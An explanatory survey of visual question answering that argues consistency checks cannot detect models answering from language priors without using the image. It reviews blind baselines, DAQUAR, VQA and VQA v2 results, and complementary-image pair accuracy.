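# Visual answers that agree with each other but ignore the image

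## What it means for an answer to be consistent, and what it means to be grounded

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a program receives a photograph of a street and the question "How many people are waiting at the crossing?" and returns a short answer such as "3". Researchers have built VQA systems to help visually impaired people with daily routines and to support medical diagnosis. Most current systems are vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text.

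*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) treats the task as a choice among candidate answers. Given an image x and a question q, the model returns the answer a with the highest probability p(a | x, q). The answer should depend on both x and q, but in practice it can depend on q alone.

That can happen because the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. The language prior is the distribution of answers given only the question, P(A|Q), as a model learns it from training data. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how skewed this distribution was in a widely used VQA dataset. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, largely because people wrote the questions while looking at the images and seldom asked about clocks that were not there.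 For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" would have been correct 87% of the time. Balancing the answers over the whole dataset would not fix this. Questions beginning "Is the man standing" mostly had the answer "no" (69%), so a dataset could contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still have answers that are predictable from the question. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced each question separately, using complementary images, which are two similar images for which the same question has different correct answers.

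A question-only, or blind, model receives the question but not the image. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) uses the accuracy of such a model to gauge the prior's strength. A model that receives the image can still behave like a blind one. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that rely on the prior "to the point of ignoring the image" and answer "2" to "how many" questions regardless of the objects.

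A grounded answer depends on the relevant content of the image and would change if that content changed. A single answer therefore can't show whether it is grounded. The 2018 work on adversarial regularization uses a graded proxy, which is how much the model's confidence changes once it has taken the image into account. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, uses a yes-or-no test in which an answer is image-reliant if it differs from the one the model gives without the image. This test is easy to run but rough. If a model would guess "yes" without the X-ray and also correctly reads "yes" from the X-ray, its answer is classed as not image-reliant. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat their count of text-driven answers as an upper bound.

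### Three kinds of agreement

A model's answers are consistent if they agree with each other on questions whose correct answers are logically linked. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea from deductive logic, where a theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Researchers look for this agreement in three places.

One kind of consistency is giving the same answer to different wordings of a question, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Can pleural effusion be identified?" Sadanandan and Behzadan count a sample as inconsistent if the answer to even one paraphrase differs, and they call the share of inconsistent samples the flip rate. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, instead measure the fraction of rewordings that leave the answer unchanged and let the model abstain when that fraction is low.

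Answers can also be consistent across entailed questions, where the answer to one question follows from the answer to another. In an example from Ray and colleagues, a model answers "red" to "What color is the balloon?" and then "no" to "Is the balloon red?". Tascon-Morales and colleagues define the relation precisely by turning each question-answer pair into a proposition. "The horse is white" implies "the horse is not brown", but not the reverse, while "the pizza is vegetarian" and "the pizza has no meat on it" imply each other. A model is inconsistent when it affirms a proposition and denies something that follows from it, whether or not either answer is true of the picture. Entailment can also link answer formats. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) compare a model's choice among several options with its yes-or-no answer about each option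 separately.

Finally, consistency can be measured across repeated samples. Many models generate their answers partly at random, so the same question about the same image can produce different replies. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, a study of chart reading, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sample eight replies per question for two baselines that compare replies in this way. Self-consistency measures how much the replies agree, and semantic entropy measures how widely they vary after those with the same meaning are grouped together.

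The word "consistency" also has a second use. Ray and colleagues score a model as perfectly consistent on a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly, which requires an answer key. A check that looks only for agreement between answers can be label-free, meaning it can be done without knowing the correct answers. This is much of the appeal of such checks, but also the source of the difficulty. Each of them, at least in its basic form, is question-varying, meaning it keeps the image fixed and either changes the question or its wording, or repeats the question.

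### A hundred bananas

Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar picture that would change the answer to a question. One question the workers could not do this for was "What color is the banana?", because bananas are rarely any color but yellow. Bananas are therefore a convenient example, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that 80 of 100 banana photographs show yellow bananas and 20 show green ones. A responder that cannot see the photographs gets three questions about each: what colour the banana is, whether it is yellow, and whether it is green. It always answers "yellow", "yes" and "no". These answers agree with each other, so the responder is consistent on all 100 photographs, but it is right only on the 80 that show yellow bananas. All three answers are false for the other 20, and a check for consistency detects none of these errors.

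A second invented responder does look at the photographs. It names the colour correctly on 95 of the 100, but on 10 its yes-or-no replies contradict the colour it named. It gets 15 more colours right than the blind responder, yet ranks second on consistency, at 90% against 100%. If its 5 wrong colours all fall among the 10 contradictory photographs, the consistency check is useful, because all 90 photographs that pass have the right colour, compared with 95% overall. The check doesn't help with the blind responder, which passes on all 100 photographs and names the right colour on 80.

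### Why a coherent blind answer always passes

The banana case generalises, and the argument is short. Write f(x, q) for a model's answer to question q about image x. Take a fixed set of questions q₁, …, qₙ, and let R be the set of answer combinations that logic permits. The check passes on image x when the combination f(x, q₁), …, f(x, qₙ) belongs to R. Now suppose the model is blind in effect, so that f(x, q) = g(q) for some function g of the question alone. The combination becomes g(q₁), …, g(qₙ), and x no longer appears in it. If g respects the logical ties between the questions, the combination belongs to R and the check passes on every image there is. Then P(pass) = 1, and therefore

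P(correct | pass) = P(correct).

A pass leaves the odds that the answer is right exactly where they were.

Requiring g to respect the ties between questions exposes some blind responders. A responder that says "yes" to everything agrees with itself across rewordings of "Is the banana yellow?", but it also says "yes" to "Is the banana green?", and a check on entailed questions will catch it. A blind function can probably respect the ties without much difficulty, because they are facts about language and general knowledge that can be learned without any particular picture. Tascon-Morales and colleagues infer them with a language model that reads only sentences. Similarly, in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), which proposes a training method, the consistency reward is written as a function of two answers, whereas the accuracy reward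 is a function of the image, the question and the answer.

The argument holds for a fixed set of questions, but over a mixed collection, consistency can correlate with accuracy even when the responder never sees the image. A blind responder might be consistent about colours and inconsistent about numbers. If colours are also easier to guess, its consistent answers will be right more often than its inconsistent ones, and the consistency check will look informative. The check is then detecting a difference between kinds of question, and it still cannot distinguish a photograph of a green banana from one of a yellow banana. Khan and Fu found that consistency across rewordings correlates with accuracy on three datasets. Their models did receive the images, so the correlation may well reflect some real use of them, but a similar correlation could arise without any.

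A blind responder may draw its replies at random from the prior, so its repeated answers to the same question may differ. With the frequencies that Goyal and colleagues report, eight independent draws would all agree about 85% of the time for questions beginning "Is there a clock" and about 5% of the time for those beginning "Is the man standing". Agreement here measures how lopsided the prior is. A user who trusted only unanimous replies would therefore trust the model most on questions where the prior is most lopsided.

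On the larger of Sadanandan and Behzadan's two X-ray test sets, 81% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of 81%, almost the same as the banana case. Real models also sometimes give constant answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test in which three vision-language models answered questions about computer-generated objects built from cubes, with the images removed. On a task about the number of visible floors, all three answered "3" to every item and scored 43%. On another, all three answered "0" every time and scored 51%.

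### What a contradiction proves

A failed consistency check is much more informative than a passed one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) set out the logic in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for any model whose answers nobody can verify directly. If certain inputs are related in a known way, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way, so answers that break that relation cannot all be true. In one of their examples, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction does not show which. They describe their approach as favouring soundness over completeness, meaning that every violation is a real fault but many faults may produce no violation.

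How many errors a consistency check misses depends heavily on which questions it links. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models moved through photographed rooms and then answered linked questions about the objects in them. One type of link joined two distances to the question of which was longer. The other joined two questions about imagined viewpoints whose correct answers mirror each other. One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave inconsistent answers on 2.9% of the distance links and 36.7% of the viewpoint links. The low rate for distances is weak evidence that the distances were right, because the models gave all their answers together at the end. A model could therefore answer the comparison from its own two estimates, even if both were far off.

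The proof of error also requires that the assumed relation between the questions really holds. Khan and Fu generate their rewordings with a second, smaller model, and many of the results are not true rewordings. A changed answer is then only a reason for suspicion, since both answers may be correct replies to different questions. With that proviso, failing a question-varying check is a valid warning of error, but passing it is poor evidence that there is none.

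### Shortcuts and stable misreadings

A model can be consistently wrong by ignoring the image, or by using the image and misreading it the same way each time. Khanbayov and Kurban give the case of a model that adds a fixed offset to every value it reads off a logarithmic axis. Rewording the question or redrawing the same data in another visual style does not change the error, so a check based on agreement counts the answer as reliable. The answer is wrong, but it is grounded by the definition above because it changes when the bars of the chart change.

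In the study with the cube-built objects, the researchers manually checked a sample of written reasoning and found visual misinterpretations in 42 of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer. The models often continued from the initial misreading without correcting it. The audit was small and exploratory, but it suggests that an answer can be consistent with everything the model has written before it and still be based on a misreading of the image.

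The banana example shows why the two failures are easy to confuse. A third invented responder looks at every photograph but mistakes green bananas for yellow ones. On the original 100 photographs, its 300 replies match the blind responder's word for word. Their replies differ only when both get a photograph of a brown banana.

| Invented responder | Colour right, of 100 | Photographs with a contradiction | Reply to a brown banana |
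|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 80 | 0 | "yellow" |
| Looks, with slips | 95 | 10 | "brown" |
| Looks, takes green for yellow | 80 | 0 | "brown" |

Asking more questions about the original photographs may not distinguish the first row from the third. Changing the image does, if the misreading responder can see the change. Swapping a yellow banana for a green one would not work, because both replies would still be "yellow".

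The pattern of errors can also suggest that a model is relying on the language prior. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that a large portion of models' wrong answers to "how many" questions are 2, 1 and 3, which are also the most frequent correct answers in the training data. Errors unrelated to the prior should vary more. This test needs an answer key to identify the errors, and it can't explain a single mistake. A model that calls a green banana yellow may have misread the image, relied on the prior, or done both, if poor light made the colour unclear and the prior favoured yellow.

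## 2015–2016: models that answer without seeing the image

A VQA model's errors are only indirect evidence that it relies on the language prior. In 2015, as the first large VQA datasets appeared, researchers began to measure the prior more directly by building question-only models and counting how many questions these models got right.

### How to build a blind model

The simplest baselines need no neural network. One answers every question with the most common answer in the training data. Another sorts questions into types by their opening words, such as "How many" or "What color", and gives the most common answer for each type. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015) used the second kind, named GUESS, alongside neural networks given only the question.

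Those networks guess better, and researchers usually build one by leaving the image out of a full VQA model. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a full model with two branches. One uses a network already trained to recognise objects to turn the image into a list of numbers. The other uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, to process the question word by word and produce a list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists element by element, and a classifier picks one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. The question-only version has no image branch and is trained on the same questions and answers.

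Training a blind model from scratch measures how well the questions can be guessed without the image, which mostly reflects the dataset. Hiding the image from a finished model measures how much that model's answers depend on the image. Researchers still run both tests, including on current vision-language models, and can easily report one as if it were the other.

### DAQUAR

In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained their model with and without the image on DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. The best version with the image answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly and the best version without it answered 17.15%, so the image added little more than two percentage points.

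However, neither score is high. People who could see the photographs scored 50.20%, so the small gap may reflect weak image processing as much as a strong prior. Some of the questions were also ambiguous. When Malinowski and colleagues collected several human answers per question, the image added 4.4 points on questions where everyone agreed and only 0.6 points where nobody agreed.

On a reduced version of DAQUAR, the best scores were 34.68% with the image and 32.32% without, but they came from different variants of the model. The first was trained to give single-word answers and the second to give answers of any length. Adding the image raised the single-word variant's score from 31.65% to 34.68% and lowered the other variant's from 32.32% to 29.27%. The reduced test set has only 297 questions about 25 images, so each of these differences amounts to about nine questions, which is too few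 to conclude much from.

Malinowski and colleagues also asked people to answer the DAQUAR questions without seeing the photographs. These people's score is 7.86% in the paper's text, but the results table has 7.34%, with 7.86% as the score of an older system. The longer version of the paper, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016), has the same mismatch. With either figure, the model that answered without the images scored more than nine points higher than the people did.

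The blind model probably guessed better than people because it had trained on thousands of other questions from the same dataset, which teach a model what answers to expect and how the annotators tend to word them. One of its mistakes fits this explanation. It answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?", when the right answer was 4, because "6" was the only answer to that exact question in its training data. Malinowski and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned something like common sense, for instance that a tea kettle often sits on the stove, but the people presumably had at least as much common sense.

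### The regularities of the first VQA dataset

The VQA dataset of Agrawal, Lu and colleagues is larger than DAQUAR, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and guessing worked even better on it. Ten people answered each question, and an answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it. The scores below are percentages, and the people and the programs answered slightly different portions of the test data.

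| Responder | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer per question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| People without the image | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Question-only network | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Same network with the image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

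The question-only network scores 87% as high as the network that also gets the image. On number questions, the full model scores only one point higher than a rule that gives the most common answer for the question type. A program that always answers "yes" does better on yes/no questions than people who are guessing.

These scores reflect regularities in the answers. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) report that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "white" to 23% of those beginning "What color are the". Goyal and colleagues add that "2" is right for 39% of "How many" questions.

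The 87% accuracy of answering "yes" to "Do you see a" questions comes from the annotators' habit of asking about things they could see. This habit can heavily skew the answers even when an object is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 photograph in 100 contains a clock tower, that 1 annotator in 50 who sees a tower asks whether there is one, and that 1 in 100,000 asks when there is none. Ten million photographs would produce 2,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 99 with the answer "no", so "yes" would be right 95% of the time. This would also explain why always answering "yes" beats human guessers. Someone who imagines a typical photograph will think a clock tower is unlikely, but the fact that somebody asked about one is much better evidence of whether it is there.

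The same habit can make "no" the more common answer. Zhang and colleagues studied yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. Twenty-two of the questions began "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%, apparently because people mention the leaves on a tree only when they are missing. Other regularities came from the clip art itself. The answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the collection had no rain.

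Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of this a program can pick up from a question's opening. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67% on the clip-art questions. A lookup table of the most common answer for each four-word opening scored 75.11%, and a question-only neural network scored 78.90%. Using only the first four words, the table therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the network's gain over always answering "yes".

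Agrawal, Lu and colleagues had tried to prevent guessing by telling annotators to write questions that required the image and would stump a "smart robot". This may have removed questions that common sense alone can settle, but it could not remove patterns across the whole dataset, which no single annotator could see. For example, answering "What sport is being played?" with certainty requires the image, but "tennis" is a good guess without it.

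### What a high blind score proves

A blind score of 50% shows that a model can learn to get half the credit on this dataset without images. Comparing a model's score with the blind score measures how much accuracy the image added, but a model can use an image without becoming more accurate. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the image. Goyal and colleagues come close to making that inference when they describe the comparison with a question-only model as a measure of how far a VQA model has succeeded in using the image.

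If a model has accuracy s with the image and a blind model has accuracy b, the two must give different answers to at least a fraction s − b of the questions, because each question adds at most one point to either total. For the two networks in the table, this is about 7%. The gap sets no useful upper limit on how often the answers differ. Two models that each get 79% of a set of yes/no questions right could agree on every question, or disagree on as many as 42% of them if they never made the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues found nearly such a tie on their clip-art questions, where the blind network scored 78.90% and two models that received the scenes scored 78.49% and 79.20%. These scores don't show whether the scenes changed many answers or hardly any.

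Scores are more informative when broken down by question type. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues did this for two simpler models, which treat a question as an unordered collection of words.

| Question type | Question only | Question and image | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what sport" | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |
| "what animal" | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| "is the" | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
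| "how many" | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |

The model with the image clearly uses it to answer "what sport" questions, but these make up less than 1% of the dataset, so the large gain hardly moves the average. For "how many" questions, accuracy fell when the model received the image. A model that had learned to disregard images completely should do about as well as the blind one, so the image may have been changing some answers for the worse. The fall could also be an accident of training two separate networks. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues give a simpler explanation of the results, which is that their image features described the scene as a whole. That is enough to recognise a tennis match but not to count chairs.

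### The behaviour of trained models

Finding out how a trained model uses its image requires testing that model. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) ran several such tests on three systems trained on the VQA dataset. The first was the two-branch network described above. The second used attention, meaning that it weighted regions of the image according to the question. The third also used attention and had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

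| | Two-branch network | Attention model | Challenge winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation set | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Questions with the final answer already given after half the words | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Accuracy after half the words, as a share of final accuracy | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Questions with one answer on at least half the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

The half-question test measured when each model's answer stopped changing as it was given the image with more and more of the question, from left to right. The two-branch network answered "2" after "How many" and kept that answer, although the full question was about the number of directions in which some benches were facing. This shows that the models made little use of the ends of questions. It is weaker evidence about their use of images, since they had the image throughout. In another example, the network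 correctly answered "grass" after "What type of surface", and it may well have got this from the photograph.

The result matters for checks that reword a question. If the opening words largely determine the answer, a rewording that keeps those words will probably keep the answer too, and the model will look consistent for a reason unrelated to the image.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested the image's influence more directly in the paper's appendix. They gave the two-branch network and the attention model each question with an average of many images instead of the real one, and then each image with an average question. Adding the real question changed the answers about 40% more than adding the real image did. They conclude that these models depend much more on the question than on the image. That is probably right, but even a perfect model should show some imbalance, because it needs the question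 to determine whether to answer with a colour or a number.

The models were also less accurate when the right answer was unusual. The two-branch network was trained on "What color are the cones?" only with orange cones, and it failed when the cones in a test photograph were green. More generally, accuracy fell as the correct answer got further in meaning from the answers to the most similar training examples (the correlations were −0.62 for the first two models and −0.47 for the challenge winner). Reliance on the prior would produce this pattern, but so would the ordinary difficulty of learning rare answers, and the correlation alone doesn't show which was at work.

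The most relevant test kept the question fixed and changed the image. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh took the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images in the validation set and measured how often each model repeated the same answer. For 56% of the questions, the two-branch network gave one answer to at least half the images. They thought this suggested that it was choosing the answer regardless of the image. But any model would reach that threshold on a yes/no question, because one of the two likely answers will cover at least half the images. The comparison between models is more informative, and the two models with attention repeated answers less often than the two-branch network.

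A model that repeats an answer across images can still be right. On questions where a model gave the same answer for between 50% and 55% of the images, the three models scored 56%, 60% and 73%, each above its overall accuracy. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh accept that such behaviour is in a sense "correct", because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its dataset. One of their examples is "What covers the ground?", which annotators asked only when the ground was covered with snow. A model that recognises snow and a model that has learned to say "snow" after this question both get full marks. They would give different answers if the image showed a lawn, but the dataset doesn't pair the question with such images.

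## 2015–2017: two similar images, one question, two answers

Researchers need a second image, in which something else covers the ground, to tell whether a model recognises snow or has only learned to answer "snow". Between 2015 and 2017, two overlapping teams built datasets in which most questions have a complementary image with a different correct answer.

### Editing a scene until the answer changes

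Zhang and colleagues worked with clip art because it is easy to edit. They showed online workers a scene with a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers had to change as little as possible and keep the question valid. If the question was "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make the woman stand up but could not delete her.

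Editors could not flip the answers to some questions, such as "Is it raining?", with the available clip art. Ten other people answered the question about each edited scene in the test set, and their majority answer did not always match the editor's intended answer. As a result, about a fifth of the balanced test set still had no partner with the opposite answer, compared with 93% of the original test set.

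Zhang and colleagues compared a blind model with two that received the scenes. One used a summary of the whole scene, and the other used attention to focus on the objects mentioned in the question. All three scored about 79% on the original questions. Their scores differed much more on the balanced test set, especially when a model had to answer correctly for both scenes in a pair to earn a point.

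| Model | Training scenes | Accuracy, % | Pairs with both right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Original | 65.98 | 0 |
| Blind | Balanced | 63.33 | 0 |
| Whole scene | Original | 65.89 | 3.20 |
| Whole scene | Balanced | 71.03 | 23.13 |
| Attention | Original | 68.08 | 9.84 |
| Attention | Balanced | 74.65 | 34.73 |

The blind model's accuracy is above 50% partly because the scoring gives credit for minority answers. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", both answers earn full credit. Always answering "no" scores 63.85% on this test set, so the blind model hardly improves on a constant answer. For the pair scores, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose majority answers were opposites.

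The pair scores help explain the earlier tie at 79%. When a model gives different answers to the two scenes in a yes/no pair, it gets either both right or both wrong. The whole-scene model with the original training got both right on 3.20% of pairs. If it got both wrong no more often than that, it gave different answers on at most 6.4% of pairs, so the edits rarely changed its answer. Larger changes to the scene might have done so more often.

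### What a blind model can score on a pair

Let x and x′ be complementary images for question q, with correct answers a and a′, where a ≠ a′. A blind model's answer is a function of the question alone, so

f(x, q) = f(x′, q) = g(q).

If the model is deterministic, it gives the same answer, g(q), for both images in a pair. Since g(q) cannot equal both a and a′, the model never gets both right, and its accuracy over such pairs is at most 50%. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016), which also tests models on the balanced clip art, describes pair accuracy as its only metric on which blind models score zero.

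A model whose answers agree with each other but don't depend on the image passes every check that varies only the question. It fails every complementary pair, in which two similar images have different answers to the same question, because it gives the same answer for both.

A blind model that answers at random can score above zero on pairs. If it draws each answer independently, giving answer a with probability p(a) and answer a′ with probability p(a′), it gets both right with probability p(a)p(a′). This product is at most 1/4, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin for each scene would reach that maximum on yes/no pairs, getting both right 25% of the time, slightly more than the 23.13% of the whole-scene model with balanced training. Yet that model did use the scenes, since it was nearly eight points more accurate than the blind model with the same training. The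 coin does better on pairs because it gives different answers half the time, but it gets both wrong as often as both right. A low pair score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's two answers differ.

### Finding a second photograph

Photographs are much harder to edit than clip art, so Goyal and colleagues searched for existing photographs that would change the answer to a question. They started from the first VQA dataset and built its successor, VQA v2.

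1. A neural network trained on images converts each photograph into a list of numbers. For each original image, the researchers find the 24 photographs with the closest lists.
2. A worker sees these 24 photographs, the question and the original answer. The worker picks a photograph for which the question makes sense and the original answer is wrong, or selects "not possible".
3. Ten new workers answer the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common answer becomes its correct answer.

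As with the clip art, the partner photograph for "What is the woman doing?" had to contain a woman. Otherwise, a model could often tell the images apart by checking whether the object in the question was present.

VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. It covers all kinds of questions, whereas the balanced clip art had only yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues had expected the differences between two photographs to be coarser than those between edited clip-art scenes, and so easier to notice, but the objects to be harder to recognise.

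### Why the balance must hold for each question

Balancing P(A), the distribution of answers over the whole dataset, would not have stopped a blind model, which exploits P(A|Q). Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and the relevant quantity here is the average entropy within each question:

H(A|Q) = Σ P(q) H(A|Q = q).

Suppose half the questions in a dataset are "Is there a clock?", always answered "yes", and the other half are "Is the man standing?", always answered "no". The answers are split evenly, so H(A) is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. But H(A|Q) is 0, and a blind model can answer every question correctly. If every image gets a complementary partner, the answer to each question is "yes" for half its images and "no" for the other half. H(A) is still 1 bit, but H(A|Q) rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the best blind model gets only half the answers right.

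In the real data, balancing raised the entropy of the answers by 56%. Goyal and colleagues calculated entropy within question types such as "what sport" and averaged the results, weighting each type by its frequency. This measure is coarser than H(A|Q), because questions of the same type can have very different usual answers. After balancing, "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis" as an answer to "what sport" questions, and less popular sports such as frisbee and surfing made up a larger share of the answers.

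### Accuracy before and after balancing

Goyal and colleagues tested a question-only network and three models that receive the image: the two-branch network from the original VQA work, the attention model HieCoAtt, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge. They trained each model on the original data, on a balanced set of similar size, and on the full balanced set. The table gives percentage accuracy on the validation questions.

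| Training data | Test data | Question-only network | Two-branch network | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, similar size | Balanced | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Balanced, full | Balanced | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

With the original training, every model lost six to seven points on the balanced test. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had been exploiting the language prior. That must explain the question-only network's loss, since it never receives an image. The other models may have lost points partly because the paired images are so similar, a difficulty that Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.

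The third row shows the effect of retraining more clearly because it uses about as much training data as the original set. Switching to balanced data added 1.86 points for MCB and only 0.07 for the question-only network, so the gain came almost entirely from better use of the images. With the full balanced set, MCB nearly regained its original score, while the question-only network remained five points below its own. The gap between them grew from 12 points on the original data to 16 on the balanced data, so guessing from the question alone could account for much less of MCB's accuracy.

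Yes/no questions account for much of this. MCB's accuracy on them fell from 81.20% to 70.40% on the balanced test and recovered to 77.37% after full retraining. In the 2016 challenge, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions but spread over about seven points on open questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the prior made very different models look equally good.

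### Both answers to the same question

Accuracy scores the two images in a pair separately. Goyal and colleagues also examined HieCoAtt's answers pair by pair. The first row shows a deterministic blind model, assuming the two images have different correct answers.

| Model | Identical answers | Different answers | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| HieCoAtt, original training | 59.9% | 40.1% | 13.5% |
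| HieCoAtt, balanced training | 49.4% | 50.6% | 17.7% |

Even with the original training, HieCoAtt made some use of the image, since changing only the image changed its answer on 40% of pairs. After balanced training, this rose to about half. But when its answers to the two images differed, both were right only about 34% of the time before balanced training and 35% after. These two figures are slightly rough because some pairs turned out to have the same correct answer.

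Identical answers don't prove that a model relies on the prior, because it may fail to detect the difference between the images. This failure is especially likely with the pairs in VQA v2, because Goyal and colleagues found similar photographs using VGGNet, the same network that supplied HieCoAtt's image features. The model therefore receives similar features for both photographs in a pair. Weak image features can't be the whole explanation, though, since balanced training reduced the identical answers by 10.5 percentage points.

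In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues found that a VQA model was poor at picking out the relevant differences between similar photographs. They ranked each set of 24 by the probability the model assigned to the original answer, lowest first, and checked whether the worker's choice was among the top five. This happened 21.65% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. The worker's choice was not necessarily the only suitable photograph, and the model may have assigned low probabilities to photographs for which the question made no sense. Even so, a model with a good grasp of the question should have done much better than chance.

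Average accuracy can hide these failures. With one point for each right answer, it equals the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. A model that gets one image right in every pair scores 50% and could be ignoring the images. A model that gets both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the rest also scores 50%, but it must be using them.

*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that won the 2017 challenge. A single network of this kind scored 63.15% on the VQA v2 validation questions but got both answers right on only 34.66% of pairs. A pair counted as right only if both answers earned full credit from the annotators, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with HieCoAtt's.

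Teney and colleagues' experiments also suggest that pair scores depend heavily on the quality of the image features. When they replaced the features of separate objects with a single set of features for the whole image, and removed attention, accuracy fell by about a ninth, to 56.16%, and the pair score fell by a quarter, to 25.93%. Putting both images of a pair in the same training batch left average accuracy unchanged and raised the pair score by half a point. That gain shrank to 0.13 points on a simpler version of the model, so it may not be real.

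Other researchers adopted the pair score. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018) tests a model on pairs with two different answers that each earn full credit, and *Enhanced Textual Feature Extraction for Visual Question Answering* (2024) still reports a balanced-pairs accuracy. Even with the full-credit requirement, a model that ignores the image can sometimes get both answers right. If six annotators answer "white" and four answer "grey" for one image, and the counts are reversed for the other, "white" earns full credit on both. The bound of zero holds only if no single answer counts as right for both images.

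### Questions without a partner

Workers selected "not possible" for about 135,000 questions, or 22% of the original dataset. Often the question was about a small object that the similar photographs didn't contain. In other cases, a different answer required something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. Goyal and colleagues think that showing workers more than 24 photographs would help, but they doubt that any photograph in the collection would change the answer to "Is the woman flying?".

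Some of these gaps occur where the prior is strongest. A model that calls every banana "yellow" may never be tested on a complementary image with a different answer, so its answers will look correct as well as consistent. The test is therefore less demanding in the unusual cases where relying on the prior causes errors.

In about 9% of the cases where workers found a second photograph, the ten new workers' most common answer was the same as the original one, either because people disagreed or because the worker who chose the photograph had made a mistake. A blind model can get both images right in such a pair.

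These exceptions also raise the limit on a blind model's average accuracy. The unpaired questions make up about 12% of VQA v2. A blind model would score about 60% if it correctly guessed all of them, both answers in the 9% of pairs that share an answer, and one answer in every other pair. This assumes a single right answer per image, and credit for minority answers could raise the limit further. The question-only network scores 43%, well below that limit, mainly because many open questions have too many plausible answers to guess reliably.

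In *GQA*, which introduces another VQA dataset, Hudson and Manning (2019) object that the pairs leave the answers to open questions "largely unbalanced". They also say the method does not cover 29% of questions. That roughly matches the 22% without a second photograph plus the 9% of the rest whose answer didn't change, though they don't give this calculation.

Their objection follows from what workers had to find. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so every successful pair contributes one "yes" and one "no". For an open question, workers could accept any different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "white" is the answer to 40 of 100 questions about the colour of a car. The partners of these 40 images show cars of other colours. If 30 of the other 60 images are paired with white cars, "white" is now right for 70 of 200 images. Its share has fallen only from 40% to 35%,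 even though every pair has two different answers.

The scores of blind models, which see only the question, support the objection. On the first VQA dataset, one such network scored 78% on yes/no questions and 30% on the "other" category, which contains most open questions. On VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues report 67% and 27% for a similar network. The comparison is loose because the training and test portions differ, but the prior clearly weakened much more for yes/no questions. The retraining results also support the objection. Switching to a balanced training set of similar size raised MCB's accuracy by 4.5 points on yes/no questions and lowered it by half a point on the "other" category.

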